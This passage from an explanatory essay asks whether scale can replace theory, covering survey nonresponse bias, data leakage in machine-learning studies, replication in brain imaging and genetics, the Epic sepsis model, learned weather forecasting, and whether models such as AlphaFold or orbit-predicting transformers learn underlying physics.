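That point about wording comes from *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers to an early draft of the comparison. They mainly argued that they had built the survey to detect changes, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and that a steady bias does little harm when measuring change. They needed a large sample to see such changes in small areas and had never meant it to make up for bias.

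They also argued that an effective sample size applies only to a particular question. Twenty people cannot rank 50 states by vaccination rate, yet by early May the survey's ranking matched the official one well. In simulations, Reinhart and Tibshirani needed a random sample of thousands of people, and in some weeks tens of thousands, to match the official ranking equally well.

The survey's error grew during the spring, but they showed that this could happen without the bias in who responded getting worse. Suppose that half the population is keen on vaccines and half is wary, and that wary people are half as likely as keen people to get the vaccine and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. Keen people then make up 80% of respondents. When 20% of keen people have had the vaccine, the true rate for everyone is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When 80% of them have had it, the true rate is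 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, although everyone is as willing to answer as before.

The example also weakens their defence. The true rate rises by 45 points and the survey's estimate rises by 54, so the survey exaggerates the change by a fifth even when the pattern of response stays the same.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, measured how much the bias affected different estimates. The Facebook survey's median effective sample size was 15 for the US vaccination rate in a given week, but 10,113 for the change from one week to the next. The difference between women and men also had a larger effective sample size than the overall rate, at 1,999 against 7, because subtracting one group's rate from the other's cancels error common to both. Some error remained, as the survey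 typically put the women's rate 5 points above the men's, compared with 7 in the official figures.

The survey measured weekly changes fairly well, but its small errors added up. It was typically off by 0.7 points, which is good compared with a random sample, which needs thousands of people to measure a weekly change of three or four points precisely. Yet between February and mid-May the official rate rose by 46 points and the survey's by 56, an exaggeration of about a fifth, as in the example with keen and wary people. Bradley and colleagues reported in Gelman's post that from late July both large surveys showed almost no new vaccinations, while the CDC's count kept rising.

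Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey in India, with about 25,000 responses a week, overestimated the vaccination rate by an average of 37 percentage points, making it about as accurate as a random sample of two people. For estimating weekly changes in the rate, it was as accurate as a random sample of 1,922 people. A much smaller telephone survey that started from a random sample was still too high by an average of 14 points.

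### What a correction needs

The standard remedy for a lopsided sample is *weighting*, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its designers did not weight by education or race. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by both, but its estimate was still more than 10 percentage points too high in late May.

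Bradley and colleagues also took one round of the Axios–Ipsos data and weighted it only by the age and gender groups that Facebook's weighting used. The resulting estimate of the vaccination rate was 2 percentage points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time. Ipsos's method of recruiting respondents mattered more than its weighting. It had given internet access and tablets to people without them, and leaving out 21 of these recruits raised the estimated rate by half a point.

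The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025) explains that weighting assumes the people in each group who answer are like those who don't. If vaccinated people without degrees are more willing to respond than unvaccinated people without degrees, counting every respondent without a degree twice does not reduce that bias.

Pollsters now depend heavily on this assumption, even when they start from a random list. One *New York Times* poll required calling 400,000 people to get 4,000 respondents, according to Georgetown University. Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* that published margins of error leave out nonresponse. According to Chooi, allowing for every possible view among the people who didn't answer would widen one poll's margin from about 3 points to about 49. Such a poll is almost worthless without some assumption about those people, which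 is a precise version of the claim that data are uninformative without theory. Yet the average of 25 polls before the 2024 election missed the gap between the candidates by only about 3 points, so pollsters' assumptions can't have been very far wrong.

A correction doesn't always require an explanation of the bias. Chooi took the average correlation between responding and voting for Trump from a 2016 survey and used it to adjust the raw answers to the 2024 survey. The typical error in a state's Trump vote fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi did not need to know why Trump's supporters were less likely to respond, only that they would behave much as they had eight years earlier. This favours Anderson's side, but as with the repairs to Google Flu Trends, somebody had to measure the truth independently, in this case by counting the votes.

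Without an official count, it is hard even to tell whether a correction has worked. Yang and colleagues adjusted the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine hesitancy using official vaccination figures and a relation between hesitancy and vaccination they had found in the Axios–Ipsos data. The effective sample size rose from 13 to 7,896. But no official count of hesitant people exists, so they judged the result against an estimate based on the same Axios–Ipsos data.

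More data can make up for flaws that are unrelated to what someone wants to measure. Misspellings in Google's trillion words of web text do little harm to a program that chooses between "weather" and "whether". People who never write online are missing from that text however much of it Google collects. Their absence hardly matters for spelling, but it would matter for estimating public opinion. Similarly, a test with a million questions could give misleading results about an AI system if its users ask different ones.

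## Whether results from large datasets replicate

The third premise of the case for scale is that success on held-out data shows success in use. People can check this by repeating a study on new subjects or by running a finished model in a place its builders never saw. Such checks show that larger samples eliminated many chance findings, as long as researchers also set strict thresholds, repeated the search on separate data and measured things well. Larger samples did much less to reduce errors from leakage and distribution shift.

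### Leakage

*Leakage* means that a model has information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. This usually inflates the model's score, and it can happen even when a researcher keeps a held-out test set.

Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, 10 of whom have some disease, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements of each patient that are as random as coin flips. By luck, the best of these measurements will agree with the diagnosis in about 17 of the 20 patients. The researcher picks that one, then sets 10 of the patients aside as a test and finds that it is right about 85% of the time. For new patients it would be right half the time. The test was misleading because the researcher had already used data from those 10 patients to choose the measurement.

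Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, made this mistake deliberately with real brain scans. They tried to predict attention problems in a few hundred young people from the connections between brain regions. With the correct procedure, the predictions were useless, with a correlation of 0.01 with the actual scores. When they chose the most promising connections using all the data, including the test data, the correlation rose to 0.48. The same mistake raised the correlation by only 0.03 for age, which they could already predict well. Duplicating a fifth of the participants also inflated the results, but putting members of the same family in both the training and test data made almost no difference.

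Larger datasets reduce the harm from this kind of leakage. With 2,000 patients instead of 20, the best-matching of the 1,000 coin-flip measurements would match only about 53% of the diagnoses. Choosing connections using all the data also did the least damage in the largest dataset that Rosenblatt and colleagues used, which covered nearly 8,000 children.

More data cannot help when an input gives away the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure. That pattern would hold in a million records, and it would still be no use for a new patient whom no doctor has diagnosed. Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types of leakage, which they sort into three groups:

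| What goes wrong | Example | Would more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases influence the building of the model | Choosing measurements on all the patients before splitting them | Often, if the false pattern is due to luck |
| An input gives away the answer | Blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure | No |
| The test cases differ from those the claim is about | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism | No |

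Many researchers would call the problem in the last row sampling bias or distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it inflates scores in the same way.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had reported leakage in a total of 294 papers. Some people still quote 329, the total in an earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which listed all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected. The running list on Princeton University's web page of the same name now includes 16 of those papers. As of its latest update, in May 2024, the list covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers, 156 of them from a single review of research on law.

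These counts don't show how common leakage is, because they add up reviews that differ in how they chose papers and what they checked. Kapoor and Narayanan think the total is far too low. They point out in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that people who look systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample. But a paper with leakage may still have reached a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence. Narayanan has admitted to several such failures in his own work.

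### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research that predicts civil wars from facts such as a country's income and whether it is a democracy. Some political scientists had switched from logistic regression to random forests and similar methods, and several papers reported nearly perfect results. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of these had leakage, the same four that claimed complex methods were better.

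In three of the four papers, the leakage came from *imputation*, which replaces missing values with estimates based on the rest of the data. If researchers impute before separating the test cases, the estimates can carry information from the test set into the training set. The other paper used predictors that were stand-ins for civil war itself.

Corrected versions of the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the remaining one, by Yu Wang, their lead in *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where a war broke out than to a randomly chosen case where one didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

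The mistakes were in the code and the data, so no reviewer could have found them by reading the papers. The reanalysis shows only that complex models had no real advantage here, not that they are worse. Civil wars are also rare, which makes any comparison uncertain. One of the other papers reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model tested on only 11 outbreaks. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure.

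To prevent leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to answer 21 questions about their model, including why each input is legitimate. A held-out test can't establish this, so researchers need theory in the modest sense of knowing how the data came about. For example, a model that predicts hypertension shouldn't use blood-pressure drugs as an input, because doctors prescribe them after the diagnosis.

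A contest in which an independent organiser keeps the test data secret requires less of this knowledge. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, published in October 2026, describes the results of one such contest, on recognising autism from brain scans. The best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the secret data, and this fell to 0.72 at a site added after the contest had closed. Some published studies that added questionnaire data had reported accuracies of 95% to 100%, though accuracy and AUC aren't directly comparable. Secrecy keeps contestants from fitting their models to the test data, but the models may still do worse on scans from another hospital.

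### How many brains

A study that is too small can produce unreliable results even when the testing is honest. Neuroscientists have long looked for brain features that correlate with intelligence or psychiatric symptoms. An hour of scanning costs about $1,000, and the typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three datasets with a total of about 50,000 people to find out how many participants such studies need.

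A brain-imaging study compared the thickness of the brain's outer layer, and how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together, with 41 other measures, including cognitive ability and mental health. In 3,928 children whose scans passed strict checks for head movement, the median correlation was 0.01. Only 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a separate group of children was 0.16.

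Small studies had often reported correlations above 0.2, and some simple statistics explain why. With n participants, chance typically shifts a weak correlation by about 1/√n, or 0.2 for 25 people. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation among 25 people must reach about 0.4. That is more than twice the largest one that Marek and colleagues could replicate, so a study of this size that finds a significant result has almost certainly exaggerated it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at that level, the number of people needed is roughly

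$$n \approx \frac{7.8}{r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.06 therefore needs about 2,200 people, the same figure that Marek and colleagues give.

They also simulated pairs of studies and counted how often both found the same significant association. This happened about 5% of the time when each study had fewer than 500 participants and 25% of the time when each had 1,964.

Stricter significance thresholds made replication less likely. In a small study, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, and it is probably a fluke that will shrink when someone repeats the study. Replication was also less likely because Marek and colleagues required the second study to pass the same strict threshold as the first. At a threshold of one in ten million, which suits the huge number of comparisons, a study would need about 9,500 participants to detect the strongest 1% of associations reliably.

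Other researchers disputed how general these numbers are. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argued in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining many brain features need fewer people. The original team responded the same day in *Reply to* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). Marek and colleagues had already found that such models did better, with a correlation of up to 0.39 on held-out children, but the models' average correlation fell from 0.46 on the data used for fitting to 0.17 on held-out data. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) criticised this way of estimating replicability from large datasets in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*. The replication rates are therefore less certain than the finding that most correlations are tiny.

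Scanning each person for longer is another way to get more data. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted cognitive ability from scans of 200 people lasting 14 minutes each, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual scores. Scanning for 58 minutes raised this to 0.40, while scanning 700 people for the original 14 minutes raised it to 0.45. They explain the difference with a formula for the uncertainty of a prediction, which in simplified form is

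$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{N\,T}$$

where N is the number of people, T is the scanning time for each, and a and b are constants. More people reduce both terms, but longer scans reduce only the second. Longer scans can still be the better buy, because recruiting each participant costs money too. On average, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective and saved 22% compared with 10-minute ones.

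Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argued in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better designs can also reduce the number of people needed. Marek and colleagues themselves recommended following the same people over time, or measuring them before and after a treatment, because effects in such studies are often much larger. They never claimed that all brain imaging needs thousands of participants.

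A correlation that replicates can still be misleading. When Marek and colleagues adjusted for factors such as parental income, the correlations became weaker, especially the strongest ones. Family income may affect both brain scans and test scores, much as air pressure affects both barometers and storms.

### Genes for depression

Genetics had its own replication crisis, which larger datasets did much to end. Researchers used to study *candidate genes*, chosen because of a theory about the disease. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, for example, so genes involved in handling serotonin seemed likely to matter in depression. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 search returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with depression. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with each other.

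Pooling the studies appeared to help. Of 26 genes with pooled results, seven showed a significant association. One analysis of the serotonin transporter gene covered 39 studies and about 21,700 people.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They registered their analyses in advance, tried several definitions of depression, and checked whether the genes mattered only for people who had experienced adversity such as childhood abuse or poverty. They found no clear evidence for any of these effects. As a group, the candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Border and colleagues concluded that most of the earlier findings were probably false positives.

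This is a serious failure for theory, though the theories were little more than educated guesses. The pooled studies failed too, despite their size. If researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, pooling the published studies keeps that bias, much as in the giant surveys.

A *genome-wide association study* tests a million or more common genetic variants, one at a time, without a prior hypothesis about which genes matter. At the usual 5% level, a million irrelevant variants would produce about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists divide 5% by a million and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Because each variant has a tiny effect, it can pass this threshold only in a very large sample. In 2019, David Howard and colleagues found 102 variants associated with depression in about 800,000 people. When they tested these variants in a separate group of 1.3 million, 87 were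 again associated with depression.

Larger studies have since added to the list. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, describes the risk of depression as spread over many places in the genome, each with a very small effect. A panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended that researchers abandon candidate genes for psychiatric and behavioural traits in favour of "well-powered, unbiased association studies", according to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2022 review.

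So a search without hypotheses succeeded where one guided by hypotheses had failed, which strongly supports Anderson's side. But the size of the datasets was only part of the reason. Geneticists also used a strict threshold and checked their findings in separate samples. Depression cannot have caused the genetic differences they found, because people inherit their DNA long before they become depressed. Laboratories can also read common variants with few errors, whereas brain connectivity is much harder to measure. In the datasets that Marek and colleagues used, the reliability of connectivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.79, where 1 would mean that repeated measurements agree perfectly.

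### Genetic scores in other populations

Geneticists combine many variants into a *polygenic score*, which predicts a person's risk or some trait such as height:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and βⱼ is its effect size in the original study. Most of these studies have relied on people of European descent. Alicia Martin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, on average across 17 traits, the resulting scores were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African descent.

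One reason is that many of the variants in a score are only markers. They have no effect themselves but lie close to a variant that does, and people tend to inherit the two together. How strongly the two are correlated depends on a population's history. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 in the population that researchers studied and 0.4 in another. The marker captures 0.9², or 81%, of the differences due to the causal variant in the first population, but only 0.4², or 16%, in the second.

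Adding a million more participants from the original population would make the marker's weight more precise but would not change the 16%. Studying people from other populations helps, as does finding out which variant has the effect. The marker's correlation is real, but it passes every test in one population and fails in another because nobody knows the mechanism behind it.

### The Epic sepsis alert

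Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treating it early saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with medical records software, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

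In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 67% of them at the alert threshold tested. Yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of these alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

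In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as an input too, a form of leakage that a dataset of 405,000 encounters did not remove. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may be correct but comes too late to be useful.

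Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. But raising the threshold would also lead to more missed cases, and it would not change the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Singh said that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Michigan's result was fairly typical. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined outside tests of the sepsis model covering 922,754 hospital stays and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest in the two where sepsis was most common. But another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will deteriorate, had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside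 tests, almost the same as the company's own figure of 0.80. A developer's test can therefore be a good guide to a model's accuracy elsewhere, but confirming that requires an outside test.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic trains it on local patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, April 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures held up. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

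The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's setting.

The AUCs also exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan because, on Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count was not yet available. The definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors ordering tests and antibiotics, so alerts that prompted such orders could have made the model look more accurate. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, since the share of patients with sepsis hardly changed after the new version arrived.

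Epic improved the model without needing to explain how sepsis develops. It changed what the model was trained to predict and let hospitals adjust it with their own records, much like the retraining of Google Flu Trends. Training the first version on more records with the old labels would only have made it better at predicting when doctors order antibiotics. All four health systems had tuned the new version before the test, so their results do not show how well it would work at a hospital that used it without tuning.

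## Where scale has beaten theory, and whether it brings understanding

The last premise in the case for scale is that prediction gives people what they wanted from theory. The best evidence for it comes from weather forecasting. Physics-based forecasts are one of the great practical successes of theory, and learned models now beat them on most measures.

### Learning the weather from reanalysis

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), run jointly by European countries, makes forecasts with two kinds of model. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) uses the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move, as Richardson proposed in the 1920s. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) contains none of those equations and learns how the atmosphere behaves from records of past weather.

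Weather instruments have always left large parts of the atmosphere unmeasured at any given moment. Forecasters fill the gaps by combining a short forecast from a physics model with the latest measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result is an *analysis*, an estimate of the weather everywhere at one time. A *reanalysis* applies a single modern version of this procedure to decades of old measurements.

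In training, AIFS receives the state of the atmosphere from the reanalysis and predicts the state six hours later. The training software compares the prediction with the reanalysis, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error slightly, then repeats this for other dates. For a ten-day forecast, AIFS makes 40 six-hour predictions, using each one as the input for the next. It doesn't look up similar days, so the arithmetic that ruled out forecasting from look-alikes does not apply to it. ECMWF trained the second version of its ensemble model, which produces many possible forecasts instead of one, with 300,000 rounds of adjustment on the years 1979 to 2022 and another 7,900 on more recent analyses.

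AIFS therefore depends on theory through its data. Where there were no instruments, the "past weather" it learns from was largely calculated from physics, and each day's forecast starts from an analysis that the physics model helped to produce. ECMWF is testing how much of this is necessary. One of its prototypes trains only on measurements and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. Experiments on past weather were promising, and the prototype now runs every day. If such models catch up with AIFS, forecasting with a learned model will require people who understand the instruments, but not people who know the equations of the atmosphere.

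AIFS went into daily use in February 2025, and its ensemble version followed in July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics model, the IFS. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, so they stay equally accurate for half a day to a day longer. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats the IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times. It also runs much faster. The second version went live on May 12, 2026. Its wave height errors are about 10% smaller than those of the newest IFS, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. On December 4, ECMWF announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

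AIFS can score well without getting the atmosphere right. In the Hadley circulation, warm air rises near the equator, spreads towards the poles and sinks again. The first version of AIFS got the strength of this circulation wrong, especially high in the atmosphere, and still beat the physics model on most measures. Clare and colleagues report that the second version gets the circulation right, but that this did not directly improve its scores.

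### When the physics model changed

In May 2026 ECMWF also upgraded the IFS, with a new treatment of oceans and sea ice. This changed the analyses, the estimates of the weather from which AIFS starts its forecasts. When ECMWF's researchers ran the old AIFS from the new analyses, its errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, although the weather had not changed.

Google's redesign of its search page may have harmed Google Flu Trends in the same way, but ECMWF tested for the problem before its own change took effect. Its researchers had five months of trial analyses from the new system. When they used only these in the last stage of training, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new patterns. Mixing in older analyses worked better (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). The retrained model clearly beat the old one when both started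 from the new analyses. Over Arctic sea ice, though, its temperature errors were up to 30% larger than the old model's had been with the old analyses. The trial data covered little of the Arctic winter, and the researchers expect more data to help.

### Heat records and the strongest storms

Critics expect learned weather models to fail when the weather is unlike anything on record, which is when forecasts matter most. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that learned models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity.

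Part of the reason may be that many learned models are trained to make the single forecast with the lowest average squared error. Suppose a city has an equal chance of reaching 34°C or 40°C. A forecast of 37°C will be 3 degrees out either way, for a squared error of 9. A forecast of 40°C will be exactly right half the time and 6 degrees out the other half, for an average squared error of 18. Training therefore pushes the model towards 37°C, even though that temperature will not occur. If the city then reaches a record 40°C, the model will seem to have missed it. A single run of a physics model follows one possible course of the weather instead of averaging several, so it may include the record.

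In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the comparison unfair. They also object to judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred, because this favours a model that predicts high temperatures too often. They compared ensembles instead, using every day of 2022 and all land areas. The two learned models came from Google DeepMind. They also included a version of the IFS with a routine statistical correction for its past errors.

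| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement over the IFS in predicting whether a record will occur, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

This is a strong result for learned models, though the correction alone recovers more than half of their advantage. It also covers only one year and one kind of extreme. A record here means the highest temperature since 1979 for one place, month and time of day. A July afternoon that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data for a global model includes plenty of similar heat.

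A harder test is to remove a whole class of events from the training data. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned model, on reanalysis from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while another had no cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. Both forecast the world's weather about equally well, but the second could not forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 and predicted weaker ones instead.

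However, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill with Category 5 storms there. It could generalize from strong storms in one basin to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones. Averaging doesn't explain this difference, because all the versions were trained to minimize the same kind of error. A global accuracy score would not have revealed the failure to generalize from weak storms, because strong cyclones are too rare to affect the score much.

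Newer models do have strong cyclones in their training data, and they predict the storms' paths very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 forecast cyclone positions better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Both Google models still underestimated peak winds, and the IFS was more accurate. AIFS also underestimates them. Developers train these models on the ERA5 reanalysis, which also underestimates cyclone winds, so the models may have learned the error from it. In that case, training on more years of ERA5 would not remove the error.

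Chalumeau and colleagues also checked the relationship between a cyclone's central pressure and its winds. Lower pressure goes with stronger winds, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. The correlation was −0.83 in the storms that WeatherNext 2 predicted, even though its training scored each variable separately. So a model can learn a regularity that its training did not directly reward, but the correlation doesn't show whether the model produces it for the same reason the atmosphere does.

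### What AlphaFold contains

Protein structure prediction is the other field in which learned models most clearly overtook calculation from physics. AlphaFold 2 drew on evolution by comparing related sequences, and on chemistry by penalizing impossible bonds. Its designers also built in some geometry. If amino acids A and B are 5 units apart, and so are B and C, then A and C can be at most 10 units apart. The network revises its estimate for each pair by using third amino acids in this way. Another part of the network gives the same answer however the protein is rotated. At the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters had not yet published, AlphaFold 2's typical error in backbone position was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's error was almost three times as large.

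AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, contains less of this knowledge. Its designers dropped the part designed to ignore orientation and trained the network on randomly rotated examples instead. They also removed most of the penalties for chemically implausible structures and shrank the part that handles related sequences. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a protein binds other molecules, including drugs. On a standard set of 428 cases, it placed the small molecule correctly in about three quarters. A widely used program that scores the physical fit between molecule and protein did so in about half, even though it was given the protein's real structure. This is what Sutton's lesson would lead us to expect, though AlphaFold 3 still needs the database of experimental structures.

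Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether such programs had learned why a molecule binds, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025). One of their examples was an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still tended to put the ATP in its original position, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

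The programs seem to have matched the input to a familiar enzyme and reproduced ATP's memorised position. This failure is understandable, because the database contains very few examples of molecules that fail to bind, and the user asks for a structure that includes the molecule, so the program has to put it somewhere. Evolution is also unlikely to produce an enzyme with its whole pocket replaced, so memorisation may work well for natural proteins. But someone designing a drug may need to know whether it will still bind after a mutation changes the pocket, which a memorised position cannot show.

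### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Nobody has a complete theory of protein binding to compare with AlphaFold's internal workings. Planetary orbits are easier to study this way because physicists know the law that governs them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used orbits to test whether a model that predicts as well as Kepler has also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

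They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded each as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, the transformer's squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the last position.

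Next they tested whether the transformer could easily learn about force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues showed the transformer the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system and trained it a little further to predict the rest. Their reasoning was that someone who already thinks in terms of gravity needs only a few examples to see what the numbers are. The transformer's predictions were poor.

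They repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's answers. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law all five times, so it was possible to pass the test.

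A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its path alone. This could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for it. In the first test they rescaled the forces within each solar system, which removes the masses, and in the second they revealed the force at two points of every orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and got another nonsensical law.

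Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *From Kepler to Newton*, where they blame the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned how the bins were arranged. Without a reliable measure of distance, it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

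Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When it could see the last 100 positions, it became a sort of Kepler. They could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less well. When it could see only two positions, the reverse was true. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

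$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to calculate the bend.

This shows that the failure did not come from transformers as such. The repair also relied heavily on theory, since the choice of two positions came from knowing the form of Newton's equations. Two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass. In the original experiment the masses varied, and a network would need at least a third position to tell a heavy sun from a light one. The "Newtonian" network also predicted less accurately over long periods than the "Keplerian" one, so anyone choosing between them by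 a held-out test would have picked the "Keplerian" network, which fits curves.

The same pattern appeared when Vafa and colleagues tested a model trained on the board game Othello. Its suggested moves were almost always legal, but when they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong while still producing a board with the right set of legal moves. It had learned as much about the board as its original task required. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team tested only whether AI had so far progressed from prediction to a model of the world, and left open whether it could.

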